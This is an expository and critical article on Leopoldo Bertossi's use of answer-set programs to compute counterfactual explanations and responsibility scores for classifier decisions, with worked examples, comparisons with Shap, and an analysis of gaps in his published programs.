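# Leopoldo Bertossi's counterfactual explanations for classifiers with answer-set programs

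## The question Bertossi asks, and what an answer-set program is

Leopoldo Bertossi is a computer scientist who works on databases, logic and causality. Since 2020 he has been developing a way to explain the decisions of classifiers, which are systems that assign a case to a category based on a description of it. His usual example is a bank client who applies for a loan. The bank runs the application through a classifier, which returns "no", and the client asks why.

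Bertossi proposes searching for changed versions of the application that the same classifier would accept, and deriving the explanation from the changes. He searches with an answer-set program, a set of logical rules that a general-purpose solver can process. Each solution contains a changed application that the classifier accepts.

Bertossi (2023), in *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the client as John, an 18-year-old plumber who earns 70K and lives in Harlem. The classifier would accept him if he were 25 and nothing else changed. It would also accept him at 18 if he earned 80K and lived in Brooklyn, though Bertossi assumes that neither change would be enough alone. So John's age explains the refusal by itself, while his income explains it only together with his address. Much of the method is about defining that difference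 precisely and computing it.

### The papers

Bertossi (2020) presented the first version at RuleML+RR, a conference on rules and reasoning. *An ASP-Based Approach to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* defines the explanations, a responsibility score for single feature values, and the program that finds both. Earlier that year, he and four co-authors had introduced a responsibility score and tried it on data, but they used ordinary procedural code and capped how many values could change at once.

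*Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) expands the conference paper. It adds a proof about how hard the score is to compute, a decision-tree example, listings of programs Bertossi ran on the DLV solver, and a discussion of features with more than two values. The journal version appeared online in *Theory and Practice of Logic Programming* on 27 December 2021.

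In *Answer-Set Programs for Reasoning about Counterfactual Interventions and Responsibility Scores for Classification*, Bertossi and Reyes (2021) applied the program to a naive-Bayes classifier, which picks the most probable label given the frequencies in a table of past cases. They printed the whole program and showed how to query it. The 2023 article is expository. Its contribution is to relate the work to older AI research on diagnosis and to argue that explanation needs logical reasoning.

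### Causes, responsibility and databases

Bertossi's work on classifiers uses a theory of causes that he had earlier applied to databases. Bertossi and Salimi (2015), in *From Causes for Database Queries to Repairs and Model-Based Diagnosis and Back*, trace it to Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's account of actual causality. "Actual" means that the account concerns one particular event, such as Joe's cancer, and not general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". To find a cause, one hypothetically changes a variable in a model of the situation and checks whether the outcome changes. Sometimes the outcome changes only if other variables change as well, and those variables make up the cause's contingency set.

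Hana Chockler and Halpern added a number called responsibility to grade causes when several of them over-determine an outcome. It is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the size of the smallest contingency set that makes the outcome depend on the cause. Responsibility is 1 when that set is empty and 1/2 when it has one member.

A small database shows how this works. In a talk, Bertossi (2022), in *From Database Repairs to Causality in Databases and Beyond*, used six facts: Store(s2), Store(s3), Store(s4), Receives(s2, s1), Receives(s3, s3) and Receives(s4, s3). The query is whether any official store receives from an official store. The answer is yes, twice over, because s4 receives from s3 and s3 receives from itself. (There is no fact Store(s1), so Receives(s2, s1) doesn't count.)

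Deleting Store(s3) changes the answer to no, so that fact has responsibility 1. Deleting Receives(s4, s3) leaves the answer at yes because Receives(s3, s3) remains. That fact has to be deleted too, so Receives(s4, s3) has responsibility 1/2. Receives(s3, s3) and Store(s4) also have responsibility 1/2, and the two facts about s2 have responsibility 0.

Bertossi had long worked on another problem, that of databases that violate their own integrity rules. A repair of such a database is a version that obeys the rules and differs from the original as little as possible. Bertossi and Salimi showed that finding causes and finding repairs reduce to each other. Turn the query above into a prohibition, "no store receives from a store", and the six facts violate it. There are three minimal ways to put that right:

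- delete Store(s3);
- delete Receives(s3, s3) and Receives(s4, s3);
- delete Receives(s3, s3) and Store(s4).

The causes are the facts that appear in this list. Each cause's responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest deletion that contains it, which gives the same numbers as before.

Answer-set programs for repairs already existed, so this result made it possible to compute causes with them. *The Causality/Repair Connection in Databases* (Bertossi, 2017) did this, and *Specifying and Computing Causes for Query Answers in Databases via Database Repairs* (Bertossi, 2017) followed the same year with a longer treatment. For every combination of facts that breaks the prohibition, the central rule in the longer paper gives a choice of deleting the first, second or third fact.

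The classifier program is derived from this one, with feature values in place of database facts and a changed label in place of a changed answer. Bertossi explains in the journal paper why it is more complicated. In the database setting, one step is enough because a deleted fact or blanked-out value never has to be revisited. In the classifier setting, a new feature value may not change the label, and the search then has to continue from the changed record.

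### Records, labels and classifiers

A feature is an attribute that takes one value from a finite list, its domain. Bertossi assumes no order among the values, so a quantity like income has to be split into bands first. One of his examples, from a machine-learning textbook, is deciding whether to play tennis based on three features: Outlook (sunny, overcast or rain), Humidity (high or normal) and Wind (strong or weak).

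A record, which Bertossi calls an "entity", is the list of values that describes one case, such as ⟨sunny, normal, weak⟩. These domains allow 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 records. A classifier is a function that assigns a label to each record, and Bertossi mostly considers classifiers with two labels. By his convention, label 1 is the decision that needs explaining (for the bank, a refusal) and label 0 is the alternative. An intervention is a hypothetical change to one or more values in the record, and a counterfactual is a changed record that receives the other label. In the tennis example, ⟨sunny, normal, weak⟩ gets "yes" and ⟨sunny, high, weak⟩ gets "no", so the second is a counterfactual for the first.

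The tennis classifier is a decision tree, so anyone can follow its branches to see why a record got its label. People can't do this with a large neural network. Many classifiers are also black boxes in the stricter sense that users can run them on inputs but can't see inside them. Bertossi's method works for these too, because it only requires running the classifier on changed records. Even someone who can see every parameter of a model may need an explanation, because they may still be unable to tell how much one value in a record mattered.

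This set-up limits the method to explaining single decisions, so another client whom the bank refuses may get a quite different explanation. The method also takes the classifier as given. Bertossi says explicitly that he is not concerned with training classifiers or learning logic programs from data.

### Answer-set programming from the beginning

Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026) describe answer-set programming as a popular declarative approach to reasoning and problem solving in symbolic AI (*An XAI View on Explainable ASP*). In a declarative approach, the programmer states the conditions a solution must meet, and a solver searches for one.

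A program is a list of rules. Each rule has a head on the left of an arrow and a body on the right, and the arrow means "if". So `d ← b` means d holds if b holds. A comma in the body means "and". A rule with an empty body is a fact, which holds unconditionally. Practical programs also contain variables, and a rule with variables is shorthand for all the rules one gets by replacing its variables with the program's constants.

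A rule's head may also contain "or", so `a or b ← c` means that if c holds, then a or b holds. The body may contain "not", which here means negation as failure. The condition `not f` holds when the program provides no grounds for f, even if f has not been proved false. Adding a fact can therefore remove a conclusion that held before, which never happens in classical logic.

The journal paper has an example with four rules:

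```
a or b ← c
d ← b
a or b ← e, not f
e ←
```

The solutions of a program are its stable models, also known as answer sets. A stable model is a set of statements that satisfies the rules and contains nothing the rules do not force. To test a candidate set:

1. Strike out every rule whose body contains "not N" for some N in the candidate.
2. Strike out the "not" conditions in the rules that remain.
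3. Check that the candidate satisfies these reduced rules, and that no proper subset of it does.

A set satisfies a rule if it contains at least one statement from the head whenever it contains everything in the body.

The only "not" in the example applies to f. No candidate in the table below contains f, so step 1 removes nothing and step 2 turns the third rule into `a or b ← e`.

| Candidate | Satisfies the reduced rules? | Smaller set that also does | Stable? |
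|---|---|---|---|
| {e} | No: e requires a or b | – | No |
| {e, a} | Yes | None | Yes |
| {e, b} | No: b requires d | – | No |
| {e, b, d} | Yes | None | Yes |
| {e, a, b, d} | Yes | {e, a} and {e, b, d} | No |

The set {e, a, b, d} in the last row breaks no rule, so it is a model in classical logic, but it is not a stable model because it contains more than the rules require. Nothing forces b once a is present, or a once b and d are present. Although "or" permits both alternatives, a stable model contains only one of them unless something else in the program forces the other. If a and b were added as facts, for example, {e, a, b, d} would be the only stable model. Bertossi's classifier program depends on this behaviour. Its main rule gives a choice of changing the first feature, or the second, and so on, and minimality keeps the program from making all the changes at once.

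The same program shows what negation as failure does. If we add f as a fact, step 1 removes the third rule, so a and b can no longer be derived and the only stable model is {e, f}.

Constraints select among stable models. A hard constraint is a rule with an empty head, and it discards every model in which its body holds. Adding `← a` to the original four rules discards {e, a} and leaves {e, b, d}. A weak constraint, written with `:~`, can be violated, but the solver keeps the models with the fewest violations. With `:~ d` and no hard constraint, the solver keeps {e, a} and drops {e, b, d}, which violates the constraint once. With both constraints, the solver keeps {e, b, d} because it is the only model left. In the classifier program, weak constraints pick out the counterfactuals with the fewest changes.

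One can also query a program without reading through its models. A brave query returns what is true in some stable model, and a cautious query (Bertossi sometimes writes "skeptical") returns what is true in all of them. For the original four rules, a is a brave answer but not a cautious one, and e is both. Bertossi (2021) applies both kinds of query to the loan example in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals and Explanations*. A brave query can show whether any minimum-change counterfactual changes both the client's city and salary, and a cautious query can find the values that must change whatever else the client does.

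### Why Bertossi wants explicit reasoning

Many popular explanation methods return a number for each feature value. Shap, a widely used one, computes the number by averaging the classifier's output over many altered records, in the way game theorists divide winnings among players. The user does not see the altered records. Bertossi argues in the 2023 article that this leaves out much of what people want from an explanation. John cannot usefully change his name to Elon, and he may not want to wait seven years to turn 25, but he might be able to get a slightly higher salary. Someone might also want to compare two counterfactuals, or check whether one exists that keeps a particular value unchanged. In the 2022 talk Bertossi added questions about more than one system, such as whether a different classifier would produce the same score. Answering all these questions requires the counterfactuals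 themselves and a language for stating conditions on them. Bertossi would like a single platform to support that language, the classifier and the computation of scores.

He gives seven reasons for choosing answer-set programming:

- It has the right expressive power and computational complexity for hard combinatorial problems.
- Its negation captures inertia, so that a feature keeps its value unless an intervention changes it.
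- "Or" in a rule head specifies several candidate changes at once.
- One can pose queries and get the results of reasoning as answers.
- A program can have many stable models, which correspond to many counterfactuals with different properties.
- Queries come in a brave and a cautious form.
- Some implementations can call an external classifier.

The fourth and sixth reasons are nearly the same, and the last is indispensable if the classifier is a black box. Together, the reasons make a good case that the language suits the task, but they don't show that it is better than the alternatives, because Bertossi's list includes no comparison with another logical language and no running times.

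In the journal paper, Bertossi also qualifies his complaint that current methods do without reasoning. Other researchers had already translated random forests, Bayesian classifiers and some neural networks into logical form and reasoned about them in that form. They mostly sought sufficient explanations, which are sets of values that guarantee the label however the other values change. Bertossi found that a logical specification of the counterfactuals behind a score was still missing. His own tool is limited in the numerical scores it can compute. Shap and the generalised responsibility score are averages over a probability distribution, and he expects that computing them for most distributions would take a probabilistic extension of answer-set programming.

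## Minimal counterfactuals and the responsibility score

Changing John's age was enough by itself to change the classifier's decision, but changing his income worked only in combination with another change. To distinguish between such values, Bertossi needs an exact definition of a change, a way to discard changes that do more than necessary, and a numerical score for each value.

### Two kinds of minimal change

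An intervention is a set of pairs, each consisting of a feature and a new value from that feature's domain. No feature may occur twice, and each new value must differ from the old one. If the intervention produces a counterfactual, Bertossi takes the original values it replaced as the explanation, so for John the explanation is "age 18", not "age 25".

Most records have many counterfactuals, and many of those change more than they have to. Bertossi narrows them down in two ways:

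- A counterfactual is set-minimal (an s-explanation) if no other counterfactual changes only a proper subset of the same features.
- A counterfactual is smallest (a c-explanation) if no other counterfactual changes fewer features.

Both conditions depend only on which features change, so if the bank would accept John at 25 and also at 40, the two counterfactuals are equally minimal. Every smallest counterfactual is also set-minimal, since a counterfactual that changed only some of the same features would be smaller. The converse is false, as an example from the journal paper shows. The example has three binary features, and the record to explain is (0, 1, 1).

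| Record | Label | Features changed from (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | none |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | **0** | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1, 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | **0** | 1, 3 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 2, 3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | **0** | 1, 2, 3 |

The entity (0, 1, 1) has three counterfactuals. The smallest is (0, 0, 1), which changes only feature 2. (1, 1, 0) changes features 1 and 3, so it is not the smallest, but it is set-minimal because neither change works alone. (1, 0, 0) changes all three features and is neither smallest nor set-minimal, since changing feature 2 would have been enough.

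The responsibility score x-Resp of a value in the record is 1 divided by the number of changes in the smallest set-minimal counterfactual that changes that value. If no set-minimal counterfactual changes the value, its score is 0. Here the value of feature 2 scores 1, and the values of features 1 and 3 score 1/2 each.

Set-minimality prevents features that contribute nothing from getting a positive score. In another of Bertossi's examples, changing feature 2 alone is again enough, and the only other counterfactuals change feature 2 together with feature 1 or feature 3. Those counterfactuals are not set-minimal, so features 1 and 3 score 0.

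### A second definition of the same score

Bertossi and Reyes score a feature value with Chockler and Halpern's formula, 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the size of the value's smallest contingency set. For a classifier, a contingency set is a set of other features that can be changed so that the label stays the same, but becomes 0 once the scored value changes too. A value with no contingency set scores 0.

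This gives the same scores as before on the table above, but it can give different scores for other classifiers. Suppose the record is (0, 0, 0) and every record has label 1 except (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Changing feature 2 alone changes the label. The only other counterfactual changes all three features, so it is not set-minimal, and feature 1 scores 0 by the journal definition.

The smallest contingency set for feature 1 consists of features 2 and 3. The empty set fails because changing feature 1 alone gives (1, 0, 0), which has label 1. Feature 2 alone is not allowed, since changing it already turns the label to 0. Feature 3 alone fails because changing it along with feature 1 gives (1, 0, 1), which has label 1. Changing features 2 and 3 together gives (0, 1, 1), which has label 1, and changing feature 1 as well gives (1, 1, 1), which has label 0. Since this set has size two, feature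 1 scores 1/3. Feature 3 also has a smallest contingency set of size two and scores 1/3.

In a classifier, a further change can undo the effect of an earlier one. For example, (0, 1, 0) has label 0, but (0, 1, 1) has label 1 again. This can't happen with the database queries from which Bertossi took the idea, because once enough facts have been deleted to make such a query false, deleting more cannot make it true again.

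The definitions agree on which values score highest, so the choice between them matters only for the lower scores. Under either definition, a positive score is one divided by the number of changes in some counterfactual. If a smallest counterfactual has *m* changes, no score exceeds 1/*m*, and only a value that changes in a smallest counterfactual can reach it. Conversely, every such value scores 1/*m* under both definitions. The journal definition gives it 1/*m* because a smallest counterfactual is set-minimal. The other definition does too, because the remaining *m* − 1 changes are too few to turn the label to 0 and therefore form a contingency set.

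### When only one replacement works

Bertossi concedes that neither definition accounts for how many replacement values change the label. If a feature has ten possible values and only one of the nine replacements changes the label, the original value still scores 1, the same as if all nine did.

*Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an example in which a bank refuses Alice a loan. Among millions of earlier customers, a clerk finds one who got the loan and differed from Alice only in being born in Luxembourg. Alice's place of origin then counts as a cause of the refusal, but it is a poor explanation, because nearly all customers who differed from her only in place of origin were refused too.

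Their remedy is the generalised score, Resp, which averages over the values the feature could take:

```
Resp = (1 − average label) / (1 + size of the contingency set)
```

The calculation starts with an empty contingency set and averages the label over the possible values of the feature under study, weighted by their probability, while everything else stays fixed. If the average is below 1, the formula gives the score. Otherwise, the calculation tries contingency sets of size one, then two, and so on, using only contingent changes that leave the label at 1. At the first size that gives a result above zero, the highest result is the score. Since labels are 0 or 1, the numerator of the formula is the probability that a randomly drawn value turns the label to 0.

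The score depends on whether the draw can return the original value. The journal paper requires the new value to differ from the old one, which suggests that it can't. In the 2020 paper, however, the computed sum runs over the feature's whole domain, including the original value. If a feature has ten equally likely values and only one changes the label, the average label is 9/10 and Resp is 1/10. Excluding the original value would make Resp 1/9.

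Counting a feature's original value among its possible values can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose one feature has two values and its only replacement changes the label, while another has ten values and six of its nine replacements change the label. If all values are equally likely and the original counts, the scores are 1/2 and 6/10, so the ten-valued feature ranks first. If the original does not count, the scores are 1 and 6/9, so the two-valued feature ranks first. Counting the original also means that Resp, as computed in 2020, does not reduce to x-Resp when all features have two values.

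Resp can also rank a value that changes the label only when other features change too above one that can change it alone. Suppose a value needs one contingent change, after which nine of its feature's ten values change the label. It scores 0.9/2 = 0.45, while a value that needs no contingent change but has only one replacement out of ten that changes the label scores 1/10. So the value with the highest Resp need not change in any smallest counterfactual, whereas every value with the highest x-Resp changes in at least one.

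### The 2020 experiments

Bertossi and colleagues tried the Resp score on two financial datasets. Their code was procedural, so the results apply to the score, not to answer-set programs.

The main dataset came from a public challenge run by the credit-scoring company FICO. It describes 10,459 credit applicants by 23 numerical features, and the task is to predict who will fall more than 90 days behind on a payment. The team dropped 588 applicants with no information, split the features into bands, and trained a two-layer model built from logistic regressions. On 1,975 test applicants, the model reached an AUC of 0.812, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The decisions to explain were the 1,020 test applicants it labelled high-risk.

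The team compared Resp with Shap and with a white-box explanation, designed by other researchers for this kind of model, that ranks features by the model's weights. They limited Resp to one contingent change, and with that limit it gave no explanation for 101 of the 1,020 applicants.

Resp and the white-box method both ranked the number of months since the last credit inquiry first more often than any other feature. Shap never ranked it first. No two methods agreed much on the top four features, though. The average overlap, measured as shared features divided by all features on either list, was 0.276 for Resp and the white-box method, 0.263 for Resp and Shap, and 0.213 for Shap and the white-box method.

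For one applicant, the white-box method ranked two features about late payments highest, although changing either one could not have changed the label. Raising the applicant's external risk estimate from 61 to 81 would have changed it, and Resp often ranked this feature first. The white-box method uses only the weight for the applicant's current band, so it doesn't account for how much lower the weight is in another band.

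The second dataset contained 284,807 credit-card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. This experiment tested whether the scores depend on how finely the features are divided. Resp's top features stayed much the same between 10 and 500 bands per feature, though its running time rose from under four minutes to about eleven hours. Shap hit the 24-hour limit with 100 bands and took over 16 hours with 500. With very many bands, no features stood out in its scores.

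The paper concludes that Resp gives explanations of "similar or better quality". I don't think the data support "better". There was no benchmark for a good explanation, and the two scores used different probabilities. For Resp, the team treated the features as independent. Doing the same for Shap would have taken too much computation, so they used the frequencies of whole records in the data, and they suspect this is why Shap ignored the inquiry feature.

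Resp could not use those frequencies either, because it needs records that differ from the applicant's in very few features, and real data seldom contain any. A theorem in the paper bounds how often a random record would get a score. For 30 features with ten values each, 10,000 data records and up to eight contingent changes, the bound is about 0.0002 (the paper prints a figure ten times smaller).

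### Shap and sufficient explanations

Shap scores are instead defined by revealing a record's values one at a time and, after each one, averaging the labels of all records that match the values known so far. A feature's Shap score is the average shift in this average when its value is revealed, taken over all possible orders. Each shift compares two sets of known features, so Shap is an average over feature subsets. Unlike Resp scores, a record's Shap scores add up to the difference between its label and the overall average label.

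Shap and Resp overlap only when a feature comes last in the order. All the other features are then already fixed at their original values, so the shift is exactly what Resp measures with an empty contingency set. The other shifts in Shap depend on records that may differ from the original in many features at once.

The record (0, 0, 0) from before, with label 0 only at (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), shows the effect. With all eight records equally likely, the scores are:

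| Score | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x-Resp, journal definition | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x-Resp, contingency sets | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Resp, original value included | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Shap | −1/24 | 1/3 | −1/24 |

All four rank feature 2 first. The negative Shap score for feature 1 comes from only one of the six feature orderings. If we already know that feature 3 is 0, the average label is 3/4. Learning that feature 1 is also 0 leaves only (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with an average of 1/2. Dividing that shift of −1/4 by six gives the score. Yet when feature 2 is 0, the label is 1 whatever the value of feature 1. A client who read the Shap scores would think feature 1 had counted slightly in their favour. Bertossi and colleagues also saw negative Shap scores in their experiments.

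"Feature 2 is 0" is a sufficient explanation here because it guarantees the label however the other values change. Sufficient explanations are closely tied to counterfactuals, which show what would undo the decision. The link is through contrastive explanations. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the label, so it is the set of features that change in one of Bertossi's set-minimal counterfactuals. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) builds on a 2020 result that each minimal sufficient explanation is a minimal set that shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa.

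In the table of eight records at the start of this section, the contrastive explanations for (0, 1, 1) are {2} and {1, 3}. A sufficient explanation must include at least one feature from each, so the minimal ones are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. This matches the table, where both records that begin with 0, 1 have label 1, as do both that end with 1, 1.

A value therefore has a positive x-Resp under the journal definition exactly when it appears in some minimal sufficient explanation. This equivalence fails under the contingency-set definition, which gives feature 1 a score of 1/3 in a case where feature 2 alone determines the label. I think this is a good reason to prefer the journal definition.

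### What a counterfactual can guarantee

A set-minimal counterfactual shows that changing certain features can change the label if all the other features keep their values. The conjunctive counterfactual explanations of Ignatiev and colleagues give a stronger guarantee, because they specify which features must take new values and which must keep their old ones so that the label is different whatever values the remaining features take.

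The smallest counterfactuals, which Bertossi prefers, can be less robust than larger ones. In the table of eight records, the smallest counterfactual for (0, 1, 1) sets feature 2 to 0, but the label returns to 1 if feature 1 or feature 3 then changes. The larger set-minimal counterfactual sets feature 1 to 1 and feature 3 to 0, which gives label 0 whatever feature 2 is. A client whose circumstances may shift before the next application might well prefer the larger counterfactual, even though it requires two changes.

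One might hope for a method that always delivers such guarantees. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that none can if it is also to meet some modest demands. They list nine properties that one might want from a method and work out which combinations are possible. Four of them matter most here:

- **Success:** every record gets at least one explanation.
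- **Novelty:** the explanation contains only values that the record lacks.
- **Weak validity:** putting those values into the record changes the label.
- **Strong validity:** every record that contains those values has a different label from the original.

Methods that return set-minimal or smallest counterfactuals have the first three properties. No method can combine success and novelty with strong validity, as an example with two binary features shows. Suppose (0, 0) and (1, 1) have label 1, while (0, 1) and (1, 0) have label 0. For (0, 0), the only possible new values are a 1 for either feature or for both. The record (1, 1) contains all of these values and still has label 1, so no set of new values guarantees a change of label, even though the counterfactual (1, 0) exists.

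A similar limit applies to explanations in terms of original values, such as "age 18". Ideally, replacing those values with any others would change the label. Amgoud and Cooper call this sceptical validity, and prove that no method can ensure it while explaining every record using only the record's own values. Their example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend. When it is freezing and the friend likes reading, the answer is the cinema. Hot weather would change that, but mild weather wouldn't. Liking skiing instead of reading would change it, but liking climbing wouldn't. Even replacing both values can fail, because a skier in mild weather also goes to the cinema.

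When features have more than two values, Bertossi's explanations show only that some replacement works, not which one. This problem doesn't arise with two-valued features, because each value has only one replacement. Bertossi keeps the changed record alongside the explanation, so the client can see which replacement works. Amgoud and Cooper's criticism of two earlier proposals with this defect, that they are "of no use to a human user", would therefore be too harsh here.

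## How the counterfactual intervention program works

The changed records come from an answer-set program that makes one change at a time. It starts with the original record, replaces one value, looks up the new label, and goes on from the changed record if the label is still 1. Bertossi numbers its rules P1 to P6. Every record in the program carries one of four marks:

- `o` for the original record;
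- `do` for a record that a change has just produced;
- `tr` for a record in transition, which may change further;
- `s` for "stop", because the record has label 0.

### The rules

The code below is for three binary features and leaves out the identifier that Bertossi gives each record. P1 supplies the facts, which are the possible values of each feature and the original record:

```
dom1(0) ←
dom1(1) ←
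ent(0, 1, 1, o) ←
```

Features 2 and 3 have similar facts. P2 puts the original record and every changed record in transition:

```
ent(X, Y, Z, tr) ← ent(X, Y, Z, o)
ent(X, Y, Z, tr) ← ent(X, Y, Z, do)
```

P3 is the main rule. If a record in transition has label 1, then feature 1 changes, or feature 2, or feature 3:

```
ent(X', Y, Z, do) or ent(X, Y', Z, do) or ent(X, Y, Z', do) ←
    ent(X, Y, Z, tr), cls(X, Y, Z, 1),
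    chosen1(X, Y, Z, X'), chosen2(X, Y, Z, Y'), chosen3(X, Y, Z, Z')
```

In the program, `cls` gives the classifier's label for a record, and the `chosen` conditions supply the new values. Two rules define each `chosen` condition. The first selects a value other than the current one, and the second excludes all the rest. A binary feature has only one possible new value, but a feature with three values has two, and different stable models can contain different ones.

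P4 stops the search at label 0, P5 forbids a return to the original record, and P6 collects the original values that have changed:

```
ent(X, Y, Z, s) ← ent(X, Y, Z, do), cls(X, Y, Z, 0)
← ent(X, Y, Z, do), ent(X, Y, Z, o)
expl(1, X) ← ent(X, Y, Z, o), ent(X', Y', Z', s), X ≠ X'
```

All six were already in Bertossi's conference paper. The journal paper's listing for its first example adds a hard constraint that discards any stable model without a record marked `s`.

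### A run by hand

Bertossi's first example (Table 1 in the journal paper) again explains the record (0, 1, 1), but with a different classifier from the last section.

| Record | Label | Features changed from (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | none |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | **0** | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 0, 1) | **0** | 1, 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1, 3 |
| (0, 0, 0) | **0** | 2, 3 |
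| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |

P3 first applies to (0, 1, 1). If it changes feature 2, the result is (0, 0, 1), which has label 0, and the search stops. If it changes feature 3, the result is (0, 1, 0), which still has label 1. P3 then applies again, and changing feature 2 leads to (0, 0, 0). If it changes feature 1 first, it can reach (1, 0, 1) in the same way. The stable model for that last route contains these statements, among others:

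```
ent(0,1,1,o), ent(0,1,1,tr), ent(1,1,1,do), ent(1,1,1,tr),
ent(1,0,1,do), ent(1,0,1,tr), ent(1,0,1,s), expl(1,0), expl(2,1)
```

The solver DLV-Complex returned exactly these three counterfactuals. Two other routes end at (1, 1, 0), which has label 1, so the added hard constraint discards them.

To keep only the smallest counterfactual, Bertossi adds one weak constraint per feature. The one for feature 1 is:

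```
:~ ent(X, Y, Z, o), ent(X', Y', Z', s), X ≠ X'
```

Each changed feature now counts as one violation. The model for (0, 0, 1) has one violation and the other two models have two each, so only (0, 0, 1) remains.

### Counts that are not scores

The program can also count the changes in each model. In a model kept by the weak constraints, every changed value has an x-Resp of one divided by this count, so the value of feature 2 has an x-Resp of 1. This formula may not give the x-Resp in other models. For example, the model for (1, 0, 1) has two changes, but the value of feature 1 has an x-Resp of 0 rather than 1/2. This is because changing feature 2 alone is enough, so (1, 0, 1) is not set-minimal.

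Bertossi suggests finding the lower scores by removing the weak constraints and asking a brave query about the counts. For feature 1, that query would return 2. Output from Bertossi and Reyes's tennis example contradicts their expectation that the minimality of stable models makes the contingency sets minimal too. The example explains why a naive-Bayes classifier outputs "yes" for playing tennis on a day with rain, high temperature, normal humidity and weak wind. One stable model changes temperature, humidity and wind, and gives temperature a count of 3. In their probability table, high temperature favours "no" more than medium or low temperature does, so changing it to either can never turn a "yes" into a "no". Temperature therefore scores 0 under either definition of x-Resp.

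Bertossi also suggests taking one feature out of the contingency set and checking whether the label still changes. This check catches the mistake in Table 1 but is not enough in general. In the last section's example, the record is (0, 0, 0) and only (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) have label 0. Undoing any one of the three changes in (1, 1, 1) brings back label 1, so this counterfactual passes the check even though changing feature 2 alone would be enough. A correct test has to consider every smaller set of changes.

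### Does the program find every counterfactual?

Bertossi says the programs compute all the counterfactual versions of a record, which is true for Table 1 but not in general. In his Table 2, (0, 1, 1) has three counterfactuals: (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). He says the program returns all three, but the rules as printed give only the first two.

The missing one, (1, 0, 0), requires three changes. Suppose the program changes feature 1 and then feature 2, passing through (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), which both have label 1. At (1, 0, 1), P3 requires at least one of these statements:

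```
ent(0,0,1,do) or ent(1,1,1,do) or ent(1,0,0,do)
```

The second is already true because the program has just come from (1, 1, 1), so the rule is satisfied. A stable model contains only what the rules force, so the program does not make the third change.

The same thing happens on every route when the features are binary. After the second change, one option is always to undo it, which would produce a record that already has the mark `do`. The first change doesn't cause this problem, because undoing it would produce the original record, which has the mark `o` instead. The program can therefore make at most two changes.

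For some records, the added hard constraint leaves the program with no stable model. If the record is (0, 0, 0) and only (1, 1, 1) has label 0, the smallest counterfactual changes all three values, which the constraint forbids. A user would then wrongly conclude that no change of values could alter the decision.

Features with three values can avoid the block described above, because the new value may be the third one, which doesn't lead back to the previous record. Bertossi and Reyes's tennis example has two such features, outlook and temperature, and their program finds counterfactuals with four changes. However, it misses a counterfactual with three changes. By their probabilities, 11 of the 36 possible records get "no", but their run found only ten. The missing record is (sunny, high, high, strong), for which their arithmetic gives 41,472 for "no" and 3,334 for "yes". Every direct route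 to it passes through another "no" record, where the search stops. A longer route through an overcast outlook avoids those records but is stopped by the same block.

Stopping at the first label 0 is harmless if one wants only set-minimal counterfactuals, since no smaller part of a set-minimal change produces label 0. The block is more serious because it can keep the program from finding the smallest counterfactual.

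The journal paper's tennis decision tree labels four of the 12 records "no", and Bertossi reports two of them as counterfactuals for (sunny, normal, weak). The rules also allow a third, (sunny, high, strong), through (sunny, normal, strong), so the reported output is incomplete even for the program as written. The program cannot reach the fourth, (rain, high, strong).

A simpler program avoids the gap by choosing a complete record at once:

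```
new1(0) or new1(1) ←
new2(0) or new2(1) ←
new3(0) or new3(1) ←
← new1(X), new2(Y), new3(Z), cls(X, Y, Z, 1)
```

Minimality gives each feature exactly one value, which may be the old one. The constraint discards every record whose label is still 1, leaving one stable model per counterfactual. Weak constraints can count the changes as before. This version needs no marks or `chosen` rules, and it doesn't produce duplicates, whereas Bertossi's program can reach the same counterfactual in several ways.

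### How hard the problem is

Bertossi proves that deciding whether a value's x-Resp exceeds a given threshold is NP-complete for some classifiers. One can check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem quickly, but no known algorithm always finds a solution in polynomial time.

The proof converts a database into a record. Each fact becomes a binary feature with value 1, so the six-fact database about stores becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Changing a value to 0 deletes the fact. The classifier runs a fixed query on the remaining facts and returns 1 if the answer is yes. A fact's responsibility for the query answer equals the x-Resp of its feature. Bertossi and Salimi had already shown that the threshold question is NP-complete for some database queries, so it is also NP-complete for the corresponding classifiers.

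The theorem defines the size of the problem as the length of the record plus the number of possible records. This can't be the right measure, because a record with *n* binary features has 2^*n* possible versions, and an algorithm allowed time polynomial in 2^*n* can classify them all and read off the score. The proof does work if the size is the length of the record alone.

Bertossi then argues that his program is no more powerful than the problem requires. In general, programs with "or" in rule heads can express problems that are thought to be harder than NP-complete ones. They lose this extra power if they are head-cycle free. The test uses a graph with an arrow from each positive statement in a rule's body to each statement in that rule's head. A program is head-cycle free if no cycle in this graph passes through two statements in the same head.

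Bertossi says that it is easy to check that his programs have this property, but Table 1 is a counterexample. These four records all have label 1, and each is one change away from the next:

(1, 1, 1) → (1, 1, 0) → (0, 1, 0) → (0, 1, 1) → (1, 1, 1)

The corresponding `do` statements form a cycle through P2 and P3. When P3 applies to (0, 1, 1), its head contains (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which are both on the cycle.

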